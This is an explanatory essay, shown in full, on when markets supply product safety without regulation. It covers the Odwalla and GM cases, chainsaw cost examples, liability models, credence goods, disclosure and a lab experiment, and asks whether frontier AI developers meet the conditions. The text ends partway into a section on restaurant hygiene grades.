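# When Do Markets Make Products Safe Without Regulation, and Does Frontier AI Qualify?

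## What does it mean for a market to supply safety?

Economists and legal scholars who study product safety start from the observation that sellers can have their own reasons to avoid hurting people. Customers who think a product is dangerous buy less of it, or buy it only at a lower price, so a firm may recover its spending on safety through sales. A market supplies safety to the extent that this motive leads sellers to take the precautions worth taking without being required to by officials. The modern literature began in the early 1970s, and its usual examples are cars, drugs, food, aircraft and household tools. The same question now applies to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

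### Odwalla and General Motors

In October 1996 the American juice maker Odwalla bottled a batch of unpasteurised apple juice that contained a dangerous strain of *E. coli*. One child died and more than sixty other people fell ill. The outbreak cut Odwalla's sales by 90%, according to Polinsky and Shavell's *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010). Earlier that year a senior vice president had turned down a chlorine rinse for the fruit because he feared it would harm the flavour. By early December the company had pasteurised juice on the shelves.

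General Motors (GM), by contrast, sold cars for years with an ignition switch that could slip out of the "run" position while driving, which stalled the engine and could disable the front airbags. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, set out the history in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (2015). GM engineers knew of the weakness before production began in 2002. A few years later GM rejected a change to the key that would have prevented many of the shutoffs for less than a dollar a car. By the spring of 2012 its staff knew that the switch could stop airbags from opening, but GM did not tell the regulator or the public until February 2014.

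GM then recalled more than two million cars, yet it sold a record 9.92 million vehicles worldwide in 2014, up 2%, according to IndustryWeek's *GM Sold Record 9.92 Million Cars in 2014 Despite Recalls* (2015). Its US sales grew by 5.3% while the whole market grew by 5.9%, according to *US market*, a summary by the automotive data firm MarkLines. If GM had matched the market's growth, it would have sold about 17,000 more cars there, on a total of 2.94 million. Unit sales don't account for any discounts GM gave to reach that total, but the claim that it lost no sales is close to the truth.

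The switch killed far more people than the juice did, so the size of the harm does not explain the contrast. How quickly the harm appeared and how easily it could be traced explain more of it. People who drank the juice fell ill within days, and health officials in Washington State connected the outbreak to Odwalla about three weeks after the company made the batch. A car crash has many possible causes, and only someone who investigates the switch will find that it played a part. Even the death toll stayed unclear. In September 2015 GM acknowledged 15 deaths, while DW's *GM deal with investigators* (2015) linked the defect to 124. GM also hid what it knew. By the time the news came out, no new GM car contained the switch, so shoppers could reasonably decide that the scandal had nothing to do with the cars on sale.

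### How much safety is enough

Economists use the word *care* for anything a seller does or spends to reduce the likelihood or severity of harm from its product. *Expected harm* is the probability that a unit sold will cause an accident, multiplied by the loss the accident would cause. If one chainsaw in 10,000 causes an injury valued at $1 million, the expected harm is $100 per saw.

The *efficient level of safety* minimizes the sum of production cost, including the cost of care, and expected harm to everyone. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a $25 chainsaw guard that saves $100 in accidents. Buyers who understand the guard will pay the extra $25, so the manufacturer includes it. To extend the example with invented numbers, the bare saw carries $150 of expected harm, and the guard reduces that to $50. Adding a $60 automatic brake would reduce it to $25. Care and expected harm together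 come to $150 for the bare saw, $75 with the guard, and $110 with both devices. The efficient saw therefore has the guard but no brake, and it will still injure some people.

This is why the aim is not zero risk. *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (2012), by the economist Viscusi, argues that safety should rise until the next improvement costs as much as it is worth, and that eliminating all risk makes no economic sense for almost any product. It follows, he argues, that an injury does not prove a product was too dangerous, because the product should be judged by its risk across all buyers before anyone was hurt. He adds that the efficient level of safety changes. When somebody invents a cheaper brake, a saw without one may become too dangerous to justify.

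GM's switch easily fails this test. The better key would have cost under a dollar a car, or about $2 million across the cars GM later recalled, and GM accepts that the defect killed 15 people. At any ordinary valuation of a life, the saving was not worth those deaths. For a decade, GM supplied well below the efficient level of safety, and its customers did not push it higher.

The yardstick has critics, and its users concede some limits. Polinsky and Shavell expressly exclude fairness and the distribution of wealth from their analysis. For AI, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, uses a different standard. It counts a system as responsibly developed if its risks are at levels "most people would consider tolerable" and the evidence for those estimates is also acceptable. The risk of irreversible catastrophe must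 generally be very low. The two standards probably give the same result for a chainsaw. They can give different results when nobody can credibly estimate either the probability or the loss, as with the worst harms that people fear from AI.

### Three forces, and two meanings of "without regulation"

Odwalla faced three separate pressures after the outbreak. It lost customers, spent roughly $12 million settling lawsuits from the families of infected children, and paid a $1.5 million criminal fine for selling adulterated juice. The food law behind the fine already applied to Odwalla before anyone fell ill.

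*Market pressure* is the gain or loss of sales and price that a seller expects from being thought safe or unsafe. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of Volvo, which has been able to charge a premium for its cars, apparently because of their safety features and crash-test results. *Liability* is the duty to compensate people who have been harmed, which courts enforce after the harm occurs. *Regulation* means public safety rules that bind a seller before any harm occurs, such as standards, licences and mandatory audits. Askell and colleagues use nearly the same division but count an industry's rules for itself as regulation. Here, voluntary standards and private certification count as "without regulation". *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a theoretical study of firms that build on other firms' AI systems, also separates safety costs that resemble liability after the event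 from rules that apply in advance.

"Without regulation" can mean two things. In the strict sense, there is no safety law at all. Courts enforce contracts and punish fraud, but an injured buyer has no claim unless the seller promised one, so safety depends on market pressure alone. In the looser sense, nobody inspects or licenses the product, but injured people can sue. Someone who opposes licences for AI models but wants victims to be able to sue holds the looser view. The two positions need separate defences, because an argument that liability makes products safe doesn't show that a market without liability would do so.

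The readings differ most on whether a seller's ability to pay matters. Under liability it matters a great deal. A firm worth $1 billion that might cause $100 billion of damage can lose at most $1 billion in court, so the threat of a lawsuit won't lead it to guard against the full $100 billion. Lawyers call such a firm *judgment-proof*. With no safety law at all, the firm owes no damages and fears only for its future sales. Solvency still matters somewhat in that case, because a warranty is worth little if the company can't afford to honor it.

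There is little direct historical evidence on the stricter reading. The American firms in Polinsky and Shavell's examples of collapsing sales were subject to courts and regulators. The Food and Drug Administration had inspected Odwalla's plant three months before the outbreak without preventing it, and public health officials later traced it to the juice. Without them, the outbreak might have been taken for stomach illness of unknown origin. Polinsky and Shavell also note that lawsuits can publicise a danger and so strengthen the market's response. Some of the apparent market pressure in these cases therefore depended on public institutions and would probably be weaker without them.

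### Six conditions

Economists have worked out, piece by piece, what has to hold before a seller's own interest leads it to the efficient level of safety:

1. Buyers can judge how safe the product is before they pay for it.
2. When harm occurs, people can trace it to the product and the seller that caused it.
3. The seller depends on repeat business, from the same customers or from others who hear about their experience.
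4. Harm shows soon after sale or use, and often enough for buyers to learn from it.
5. The people whom the product might harm are the people who buy it.
6. The seller can pay for the damage that its product could cause.

The list is a synthesis, and much of it is already in Polinsky and Shavell, who expect buyers to react weakly when losses are small, infrequent, hard to trace to a product, delayed by many years or concealed. The conditions on tracing and timing come almost directly from their work, and concealment is one of several reasons buyers misjudge a product. The list has no separate condition for small losses because they seldom matter much, though they can add up when a product does a little damage to millions of people.

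The same article adds the condition that the victims be buyers. Polinsky and Shavell observe that a pizza parlour loses customers if its pizzas poison people, but probably not if its delivery drivers hit pedestrians. They point to Exxon, whose revenue rose from $22.2 billion in the quarter of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989 to $23.6 billion in the next. Revenue also depends on the price of oil, so the figures are only suggestive, but they show no noticeable boycott.

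Polinsky and Shavell say less about repeat business, mainly that large firms with several product lines and long horizons guard their reputations. Geistfeld's survey of the economic research, *Products Liability* (1997), explains that a brand name works as an implicit guarantee because the seller needs quality good enough to bring buyers back. The solvency condition comes from writing on liability. Viscusi mentions that some firms use bankruptcy proceedings to reduce the claims against them, and he treats this as an exceptional case that neither the market nor the courts may handle adequately. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether frontier AI companies in particular will be judgment-proof.

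Polinsky and Shavell argue that product liability is often not worth its cost for widely sold goods, in large part because market forces and regulation already keep those goods fairly safe. Other scholars dispute that. But their list of cases where market pressure fails is especially useful here because their thesis gave them some reason to play those cases down.

All six conditions are matters of degree, and strength in one can partly make up for weakness in another. Geistfeld explains, for instance, that a seller who must pay for every injury has to build the expected harm into its price, so a buyer who knows nothing about the risks can choose the cheapest product. A market that fails one condition may therefore still supply safety, but something else has to compensate for that failure.

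Writers on AI have arrived at much the same list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review by a large group of experts, warns that private firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. A *third party* is someone harmed by a product they neither bought nor chose to use.

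### Who sells frontier AI, who buys it, and who might get hurt

A frontier developer trains a model, then usually runs it on its own or rented computers and sells access. Consumers use a chat assistant, either free or for a monthly fee. Businesses use a programming interface to build the model into a product or an internal process. A business that does this is a *deployer*, such as a bank whose customer-service assistant runs on a developer's model. Governments also buy access. Some developers also publish models as files that anyone can download and run, so some of their users have no commercial relationship with them.

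AI products can harm their users, the businesses that deploy them, and third parties. A user may follow bad medical advice from an assistant. A deployer may face complaints because its assistant promised customers refunds the business never meant to give, or leaked their data. Third parties face the widest range of harms. Askell and colleagues point out that a biased tool for pre-trial risk assessment is more likely to hurt people accused of crimes than the authorities that bought it, and that a faulty AI system inside critical infrastructure could injure a large part of society. Askell and colleagues also count deliberate misuse, in which the customer may cause the harm, and slower social damage such as lost jobs or declining trust in what people read online.

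Askell and colleagues concluded that AI companies have the same kinds of incentive to be careful as other companies, but that these "appear to be weaker than they are in other industries". They wrote in 2019, before any developer sold a chat assistant like today's, so they had to argue from the nature of the technology rather than from a sales record. Polinsky and Shavell, however, expect market pressure to work best on widely sold products, because journalists and regulators watch those closely and a big seller has more to lose, and frontier AI has since become widely sold. That should help with harms that customers suffer and reporters can see, such as the bad medical advice. It does much less to protect a hospital that buys nothing from the developer but loses its patient records to a criminal who used the model to write malware.

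## When would a market get safety right with no safety law at all?

A seller that owes injured customers nothing still has to persuade people to buy. If buyers know the risk, they will pay less for a more dangerous product, and the seller loses in price what it would otherwise have paid in damages. In *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, Daughety and Reinganum (2010) express this idea in a short piece of algebra and then relax its assumptions one at a time.

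In the idealized model, only the buyer can get hurt, and the buyer can see before paying how much care the seller has taken. Buyers and sellers are also risk-neutral, so a 1% chance of losing $10,000 bothers them as much as losing $100 for certain.

### The seller's full cost

Let x stand for the seller's care. More care lowers the expected harm from each unit, h(x), and raises the cost of producing it, c(x). A buyer who consumes q units will pay this much for another one:

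p(q; x) = α − βq − u(x)

Here α is what the first unit would be worth if it could not hurt anyone, and β is the rate at which further units lose their appeal. The last term, u(x), is the loss per unit that the buyer expects to bear after any compensation, and the buyer subtracts it dollar for dollar. The seller pays c(x) to make each unit and expects to pay v(x) in damages and legal fees. A monopolist that sells q units to each of N buyers therefore earns:

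[α − βq − u(x)]Nq − [v(x) + c(x)]Nq

Care appears in this formula only through the sum u(x) + v(x) + c(x), which Daughety and Reinganum call the full marginal cost. Each dollar of expected harm costs the seller a dollar, either through a lower price or through damages. At any quantity, the seller earns most by choosing the level of care that minimizes this sum. Because the product harms only its buyers, the sum includes every cost that a unit imposes on anyone, so the most profitable level of care is also the efficient one.

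### Three chainsaws

In Polinsky and Shavell's chainsaw example, suppose the bare saw costs $200 to make, the $25 guard works as before, and the $60 automatic brake is now better and would reduce expected harm to $10. Injured buyers have no legal claim, so they bear all of the harm.

| Saw | Production cost | Expected harm | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | $200 | $150 | $350 |
| Guard | $225 | $50 | $275 |
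| Guard and brake | $285 | $10 | $295 |

If many firms compete, the guarded saw sells for its production cost of $225, and a buyer who allows for injuries treats it as costing $275. A rival could save $25 by leaving off the guard, but it would have to sell the bare saw for $125, which is $75 below cost, to offer an equally good deal. A rival that added the brake would need to charge at least $285, but buyers would pay only $265. So firms fit the guard and leave off the brake, which would prevent $40 of harm at a cost of $60.

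### Why a monopolist fits the same guard

According to Geistfeld, an early and influential argument for regulating product safety through the courts was that manufacturers with market power could get away with selling unsafe goods. The idealized model doesn't support that argument. A competitive firm can't influence the market price, so Daughety and Reinganum replace α − βq in the profit formula with P, the market price of a version of the product that causes no harm. The firm's profit is then [P − u(x)]Nq − [v(x) + c(x)]Nq. This formula still subtracts the sum u(x) + v(x) + c(x) for each unit sold, and the firm minimizes that sum for the same reason as before.

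Suppose the most any buyer would pay for a saw that could not hurt anyone is $475, and the price must fall by $1 for each additional thousand saws sold. Competing firms would sell 200,000 guarded saws at $225. A monopolist would sell 100,000 guarded saws at $325 and make $10 million, compared with at most about $3.9 million from bare saws and $8.1 million from saws with the brake. Its customers would pay $100 more than under competition, and some people who would have bought a saw at the competitive price would go without, but the saws would be just as safe.

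Geistfeld explains that once a seller has cut safety below the efficient level, each further dollar it saves on safety adds more than a dollar to the buyer's expected injury costs. An informed buyer lowers the price they are willing to pay by that full amount, so a monopolist earns more by raising its price than by cutting safety.

### Who pays for the injury

Now suppose the law changes to *strict liability*, which makes a seller pay for the harm its product causes, however careful the seller was. Assume for now that lawsuits cost nothing. The buyer's expected loss u(x) falls to zero, and the seller's liability cost v(x) rises to h(x). The price of the guarded saw rises from $225 without a right to compensation to $275 with one. The sum of the three terms is unchanged for every saw, so sellers fit the same guard and sell the same number of saws.

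This result goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that if people could bargain without cost, they would arrive at the same use of resources wherever the law first placed responsibility for a harm. McKean (1970), in *Products Liability: Trends and Implications*, applied the argument to injuries from products, using invented figures for broken arms. Drivers can prevent three broken arms for $100 in total, and a fourth and fifth for $100 each. Car makers can prevent two for $100 in total. The cheapest way to prevent five is for drivers to prevent three and car makers two, which costs $200. Leaving all five to the drivers would cost $300. When bargaining is free, the two groups will find the cheaper split whichever of them is liable, because they can share the $100 they save.

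The standard reference for sellers and informed buyers is Hamada's *Liability rules and income distribution in product liability* (1976). In Geistfeld's presentation, the buyer considers a *full price*, P = p + s + r(s)L, where p is the cost of the product without safety spending, s is the safety spending, r(s) is the probability of injury and L is the loss. (This P includes the harm, unlike the P in the competitive firm's profit.) Sellers compete to offer the lowest full price, so they spend on safety until the last dollar reduces the expected loss from injuries by one dollar. They spend the same amount whether the buyer or the seller bears the expected loss, r(s)L. Hay and Spier's *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (2005) explains in a footnote that this is because buyers and manufacturers absorb the cost of injuries jointly, so they have a joint interest in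 the right precautions.

Lawsuits cost money, and in the idealized model that is enough to make strict liability worse than no liability. Daughety and Reinganum write k(x) for the litigation costs that each side expects per unit. Strict liability raises full marginal cost from h(x) + c(x) to h(x) + 2k(x) + c(x). Polinsky and Shavell report that the two sides together spend, on average, more than a dollar on legal expenses for every dollar that victims of product accidents receive through the courts. If they spend exactly a dollar, and every injured buyer sues and recovers in full, the full cost rises to $500 for the bare saw, $325 for the guarded saw, and $305 for the saw with the brake.

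Strict liability has led sellers to fit the brake. The saw is safer, but people are worse off because the full cost of a saw has risen from $275 to $305 and competitive sales have fallen from 200,000 to 170,000. The brake is worth its price only because each accident now brings a lawsuit. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, argues that lawsuits are worth having only if the harm they prevent, minus the cost of the extra care, exceeds the cost of litigation. Here the lawsuits prevent $40 of harm by prompting $60 of extra care, so they would fail this test even if litigation cost nothing.

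*Negligence* does better. Under this rule, a seller pays only if it took less care than the court's standard requires. If that standard requires the guard, sellers fit it, buyers know that a lawsuit would fail, and nobody sues, so the outcome is the same as with no liability. If some buyers sue anyway, negligence too is worse than no liability. No liability is therefore at least as good as either alternative, but only because buyers' willingness to pay would lead sellers to fit the guard even without the threat of a lawsuit.

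### What the result assumes

Daughety and Reinganum state four assumptions, A1 to A4, and list several matters they leave out. Most of these correspond to one or more of the six conditions.

| Assumption or omission | Condition that restores it |
|---|---|
| A1. Buyers can observe care before they buy, and a court can verify it afterwards | Buyers can judge safety |
| A2. Seller and buyer are equally well or equally badly informed about the probability and size of the harm | Buyers can judge safety |
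| A3. The seller learns nothing privately between the sale and the harm | Repeat business, if harm is prompt and traceable |
| A4. The cost of care is proportional to output | None |
| Left out: harm to third parties | The people harmed are the buyers |
| Left out: bankruptcy | The seller can pay |
| Left out: buyers' errors | Buyers can judge safety, helped by harm that shows soon |

Buyers in the idealized model know the risk before they pay, so they don't need to learn from accidents or punish a seller by not buying again. The model therefore doesn't depend on traceable harm, prompt harm or repeat business. These three conditions matter when buyers can't tell at the time of sale how careful a seller is. The seller then can't charge more for being careful, and in a single sale it would do the minimum. If buyers purchase repeatedly, they may learn from experience which sellers are careful,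 provided that the harm appears while they are still buying and they can trace it to a seller.

Solvency also doesn't matter, because a seller that owes no damages can't default on them. With no safety law, the result therefore depends mainly on two of the six conditions, that buyers can judge the risk and that they are the ones who bear it. The other four either help buyers learn about the risk or make liability work.

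The second assumption can hold even when the buyer and the seller are equally ignorant of a danger. If nobody suspects that a coating on the saw's handle causes cancer, both share the same mistaken estimate of the risk. The seller will take the care that seems best given that estimate, which may be far too little.

GM's long silence about its ignition switch shows why the third assumption matters. Daughety and Reinganum extend their model to include a seller that discovers after the sale how much harm its product will do. Warning a buyer is worthwhile if that harm exceeds the value of using the product plus the cost of the warning. With no liability, the seller keeps quiet because it already has the buyer's money. Buyers foresee this and pay less from the start, so the seller loses too, and would have been better off under a rule that forced it to warn them. A seller that wants repeat customers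 has some reason to warn them anyway. GM wanted repeat customers, but drivers had little chance of connecting a crash with the switch.

None of the six conditions restores the fourth assumption. Fitting an airbag adds to the cost of every car, but inventing and testing a reliable airbag costs the same however many cars the firm sells. Much of what a frontier AI developer spends on testing a model before release is probably also a fixed cost. When care involves large fixed costs, a seller's choice of care depends on how much it expects to sell, and the number of competitors begins to matter.

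The result fails more directly when a product harms outsiders. Hay and Spier mention a lawnmower that flings a stone into a neighbour's eye. The buyer reduces what they will pay for the mower only by the losses they expect to bear themselves, so if the law gives the neighbour no claim, neither the buyer nor the seller has a financial reason to prevent the injury.

Even an injury to the buyer can have this effect if somebody else pays for it. Geistfeld points out that health insurers ordinarily don't adjust premiums for the products their customers buy. A fully insured buyer therefore compares saws on price alone and chooses the one without a guard, despite knowing all the risks. Partial insurance is enough in the chainsaw example, because the guard costs $25 and prevents $100 of harm. Once insurance covers more than three-quarters of the loss, a buyer is better off without the guard. The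 insurer, and through it everyone else who pays premiums, then bears the loss much as the neighbour does. Insurance can't undo pain or restore a lost hand, which limits the problem for serious injuries.

### A benchmark rather than a description

The algebra proves that the market supplies the efficient level of safety unaided if the assumptions hold, but it can't show that they hold for any real product. Goldberg's *Economics of Product Safety and Imperfect Information* (1974) made this objection to an early analysis that, like the idealized model, assumed fully informed buyers. Goldberg argued that safety is a problem only when buyers are badly informed, so policy advice drawn from such a model is suspect. The objection is strong because buyers' lack of information is the most common reason for wanting a safety law, and the model assumes it away.

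The economists who use the benchmark mostly accept this. McKean called the assumptions behind Coase's result "fairly heroic" and treated the result as a starting point. Polinsky and Shavell add to their chainsaw example that real consumers are not perfectly informed, so market incentives will generally produce less than the best level of safety. Daughety and Reinganum conclude that the idealized model has "significant limitations" as a guide to policy. They also observe that Polinsky and Shavell rely on such a model to argue that the law should make firms pay for harm to third parties but not for harm to customers.

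Perfect information isn't always enough either. In the formula for willingness to pay, every buyer subtracts the same u(x). But suppose the guard saves a professional logger $180 in expected injuries and saves someone who cuts firewood twice a year only $20. A monopolist that sells one model to both has to set a price that the occasional user will accept. Adding the guard lets it charge only $20 more, so it leaves the guard off, even though the average saving is $100 if the two groups are the same size. It could solve the problem by selling two models, if the market is big enough for both. In a related result, *Product safety, contracts, and liability*, a theoretical article, finds that when buyers differ in certain ways, the firm disclaims liability in its contracts and spends too little on safety, and it takes legal intervention to make it spend more.

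The outcome in the competitive market with no liability is efficient, but the people who are injured bear the whole $10 million of expected harm from the 200,000 guarded saws. Each buyer paid $50 less for a saw than they would have under costless strict liability. A risk-neutral buyer considers that a fair exchange for the chance of injury, but Daughety and Reinganum concede that real consumers are especially likely to be risk-averse. Risk-averse buyers might well pay more than $50 for a seller's warranty or their own insurance policy that covers the loss.

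## Can buyers tell how safe the product is?

The idealized model works only if buyers can look at a chainsaw in the shop and work out how much its guard will save them. Economists sort goods by when, if ever, buyers can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished *search goods*, such as clothes, whose quality buyers can inspect before paying, from *experience goods*, such as wine, whose quality they learn only through use. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added *credence goods*, whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them.

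Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) point out in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that researchers use "credence good" in two ways. Some mean an expert's service, such as a car repair, where the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new parts. Others mean a quality that is expensive to check before or after purchase, such as whether a fishing crew caught tuna without harming dolphins. Safety is usually a credence good in the second sense. For example, a driver who goes five years without a crash learns almost nothing about how well the airbag works.

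Most products mix these qualities. A buyer can see a chainsaw's guard in the shop and learn how hard the saw kicks from an hour's work, but won't find out whether the brake stops the chain in an emergency until one happens. A seller can therefore have good reasons to take care over one part of a product and none over another.

### Why hidden care falls to the minimum

Daughety and Reinganum work out what happens when neither buyers nor courts can observe care. Buyers now pay according to the care they expect, written x̂, while the seller's costs depend on the care it actually takes, x. If each buyer wants one unit and the seller owes no damages, the seller earns this much per unit:

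α − h(x̂) − c(x)

Taking more care raises the seller's cost, c(x), but doesn't change the care buyers expect, x̂, because nobody can see the extra care. The seller therefore earns most by taking as little care as it can, and buyers who understand this correctly expect the minimum.

The argument is a version of George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good used car from a bad one will pay only for average quality. Owners of good cars then keep them, average quality drops, and in the worst case only the bad cars, or "lemons", remain for sale. Unlike the saw maker, which chooses how safe to make its product, Akerlof's sellers have cars whose quality is already set. But in both cases, sellers can't charge more for better quality.

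Suppose the chainsaw's $25 guard were an internal part that buyers can't see. Every firm would leave it out. Buyers would expect this, but they still couldn't get the guarded saw they would prefer. They would face the bare saw's full cost of $350 instead of $275. With the demand figures used earlier, competing firms would sell 125,000 saws instead of 200,000.

The earlier ranking of legal rules also reverses when care is hidden. If nobody can see the guard, the full cost of a saw is $305 with strict liability and $350 without it. Strict liability still works because a court only has to establish that the saw caused the injury, so the seller pays for its own carelessness whether or not anyone can observe it. Daughety and Reinganum note that the firm may also prefer this rule. In the example, firms would sell 170,000 saws under strict liability instead of 125,000.

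### Buyers who misjudge the risk

Buyers can also see a safety feature but misjudge what it does, a case Michael Spence analysed in 1977. Geistfeld explains that the seller then spends on safety until the last dollar reduces buyers' *estimate* of their injury costs by one dollar, regardless of its effect on the actual costs.

Suppose buyers think the guard will save them $20, when it will really save them $100. A firm that fits the guard has to charge $25 more, so it loses sales to firms that leave it off. Each buyer who goes without the guard is $75 worse off than they would be with it.

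Whether buyers will pay for a precaution depends on how much they think it reduces the risk. A buyer who is terrified of chainsaws may still not pay for a guard if they believe a saw with one is just as dangerous. The overall level of fear mainly affects how many saws people buy. If firms did fit the guard but buyers estimated the remaining harm at $10 instead of $50, they would buy 240,000 saws instead of 200,000, and more people would get hurt.

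Buyers can also overvalue safety, which leads firms to provide too much of it. If buyers think the $60 brake prevents $70 of harm when it prevents only $40, firms will fit it. Geistfeld regards this as inefficient but sees little sense in setting up a public system to make products more dangerous. The case for intervening therefore depends on buyers undervaluing safety, and scholars who have read the same psychological research disagree about whether they do. Alan Schwartz concludes that consumers tend to overestimate product risks, while Howard Latin thinks they usually underestimate them. Both accept that people overestimate risks that someone has drawn to their attention. Geistfeld sides with Latin, because most people are rarely injured by products and wrongly conclude from this that they have nothing to worry about.

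### Can sellers prove that they are safe?

A seller that adds a safety feature buyers can't see has good reason to tell them about it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that this motive could be enough to make sellers disclose all they know about safety, if sellers can prove their claims at no cost.

A market might have equal numbers of three saws that look identical but have expected harms of $10, $50 and $150. If no seller discloses how safe its saw is, buyers subtract the average harm, $70, from what they will pay. The maker of the safest saw can raise its price by $60 by proving how safe it is. The average harm among the remaining saws is then $100, so the maker of the saw with $50 of expected harm can charge $50 more by offering proof too. Buyers can then infer that any saw without proof is the most dangerous kind. Economists call this process *unraveling*. If it worked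 reliably, laws that force firms to disclose risks would be unnecessary.

The process stalls if proof is expensive. Suppose proof costs $55 per saw. The maker of the safest saw still pays for it, but the maker of the $50 saw would spend $55 to gain $50, so it offers no proof. Buyers then treat its saw like the most dangerous one. Daughety and Reinganum report this general pattern from the literature, in which only the best products come with proof.

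Unraveling also depends on buyers being suspicious when a seller discloses nothing. In *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* (2006), Daughety and Reinganum find that if even a small fraction of buyers naively assume the product is always very safe, profits rise for safer and less safe products alike, and sellers have less incentive to disclose. Sellers may also worry that any mention of danger will scare buyers away, which Geistfeld suggests is one reason even makers of very safe products say little about risk. A saw labeled "only one serious injury per 100,000 saws" may sell worse than one whose label doesn't mention injuries.

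*Incomplete Disclosure*, an empirical study of a voluntary grading scheme for restaurant hygiene, finds that the better A-grade restaurants tended not to display their grades, while weaker As and stronger Bs displayed theirs to stand out from the rest. The study explains this as *countersignaling*, in which the best restaurants use silence as a sign of confidence. Diners who assumed that a missing grade meant poor hygiene would sometimes avoid the cleanest restaurants.

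A law that makes disclosure compulsory would stop sellers from withholding what they know about safety, but it can also discourage them from testing. Sellers often have to run tests to find out how safe their products are, and if they must publish the results, some will choose not to test. Daughety and Reinganum cite theoretical work from 1985 and 1994 that shows this effect.

### Warranties, prices and well-informed shoppers

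A warranty can spare buyers from having to judge safety. If the seller promises to pay for every injury, the price includes the expected cost of those injuries, as it does under strict liability. If settling claims cost nothing, the guarded saw would then be the cheapest saw sold with a full warranty, and buyers could choose it on price alone.

Few sellers offer full compensation for injuries, and Geistfeld's main explanation is that sellers are expensive insurers. A health insurer pays when a customer presents a medical bill, but a manufacturer pays only if its product caused the injury, and proving that can take lawyers and experts. Buyers who already have health insurance would also pay twice for some of their coverage. A buyer with a full warranty also has less reason to use the product carefully.

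Warranties also work less well when buyers underestimate harm. Suppose disputes make warranty claims as costly as the lawsuits in the earlier example, so the cheapest fully warranted saw costs $305. Buyers should prefer it to an unwarranted bare saw with a full cost of $350. But if they think the bare saw's expected harm is only $80, they will estimate its full cost at $280 and turn down the warranty.

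Buyers can also infer safety from price. Suppose there's no liability and a monopolist knows whether its saws have the hidden guard. If buyers could see the guard, the monopolist would charge $325 for a guarded saw. Because they can't, a seller of unguarded saws could also charge $325, pass them off as guarded, and make $12.5 million instead of the $3.9 million it would make by selling them as unguarded. A seller of guarded saws can prevent this only by raising its price to about $406, where sales are so low that a seller of unguarded saws would rather charge less and sell more.

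Buyers can then infer that the expensive saw is the safe one. But its maker sells about 19,000 saws instead of 100,000 and earns about $3.4 million, less than the $3.9 million it could have earned by honestly selling bare saws. This result doesn't depend much on the particular numbers. At the lowest price that deters imitation, an imitator would earn no more than an honest seller of bare saws, and the maker of guarded saws earns less than the imitator would because each guarded saw costs $25 more to make. So in this simple setting, price gives makers no reason to add the guard, even though it can reveal which saws are safe.

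Under strict liability, a low price rather than a high one can signal safety, because a safer saw may be cheaper to supply once expected damages are included. A buyer would need to know a good deal about the law and the market to interpret the price correctly. Geistfeld doubts that most buyers could, and he cites a study that found price might indicate quality only for frequent but unimportant purchases.

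Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued, more hopefully, that a minority of well-informed shoppers can protect everyone else. Suppose only some buyers know how to look for the guard, and the rest assume it's there. Leaving it off would raise the monopolist's profit per saw from $100 to $125, but no informed buyer would pay $325 for a saw without it. If the price stays the same, leaving off the guard raises total profit only when fewer than one buyer in five is informed.

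The fraction of informed buyers needed to deter cheating depends heavily on the profit margin. If competition had cut the margin to $5 and leaving off the guard would raise it to $30, a seller would cheat unless more than five in six buyers could tell. Informed buyers also protect the others only if the seller can't tell which buyers are informed. Surgeons often can. Dulleck and colleagues mention a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. The doctors' knowledge seems to have protected their own families but not other patients.

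### An experiment with dishonest experts

Dulleck and colleagues tested several of these remedies in a laboratory with 936 students, who traded for 16 rounds in groups of four sellers and four customers. In each round a customer had a problem that was minor or major with equal probability, and only the seller knew which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and fixed minor problems. An expensive one cost 6 points and fixed both kinds. A customer whose problem was fixed got 10 points, minus the price. If a customer and seller didn't trade, each got 1.6 points.

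The experimenters switched four features on and off in every combination, creating 16 versions of the market. With *liability*, sellers had to provide a treatment that worked. With *verifiability*, they could charge only for the treatment they had provided. With *reputation*, customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and with *competition*, customers could choose among all four sellers.

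Standard theory predicts that a market with none of these features will collapse. Customers expect sellers to provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. The cheap treatment works half the time, so it is worth 5 points to them. Because they can get 1.6 by staying out and prices had to be whole numbers, they will pay at most 3. A seller who charges 3 earns only 1, less than it gets by not trading. Theory also predicts that either liability or verifiability alone will make the market fully efficient.

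Liability worked almost as well as predicted, but verifiability had little effect. In the markets without reputation or competition, customers traded about half the time without liability and more than 80% of the time with it. Efficiency, roughly the share of the possible gains from trade that people realised, rose from below 20% to above 80%. Without liability, sellers often gave customers with major problems the cheap treatment. They did so in 53% of cases without verifiability and 60% with it. Verifiability should have helped because sellers could have set prices that earned them the same profit on either treatment, which would have made their advice trustworthy. Few did this, and most set prices that made the cheap treatment more profitable.

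Reputation had little effect on efficiency. Competition lowered prices and led almost everyone to trade, but without liability it did not raise efficiency, because sellers still frequently gave customers inadequate treatment. Some sellers behaved better than the theory predicts. With none of the protections, 27% gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds.

The participants were students playing for an average of 14 euros, and liability in the experiment made inadequate treatment impossible, whereas real courts make sellers pay for some of it later. But customers learned after every round whether the treatment had worked, while the owner of a saw with a defective brake may not find out for years. So many sellers cheated anyway that the result is a poor sign for markets where buyers get worse feedback.

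### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to show filthy restaurant kitchens. Within weeks the county passed an ordinance, effective January 1998, requiring restaurants to display their health inspection grades. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but restaurants had not posted the results on the door. The change let economists study what happens when buyers learn something that sellers already knew.

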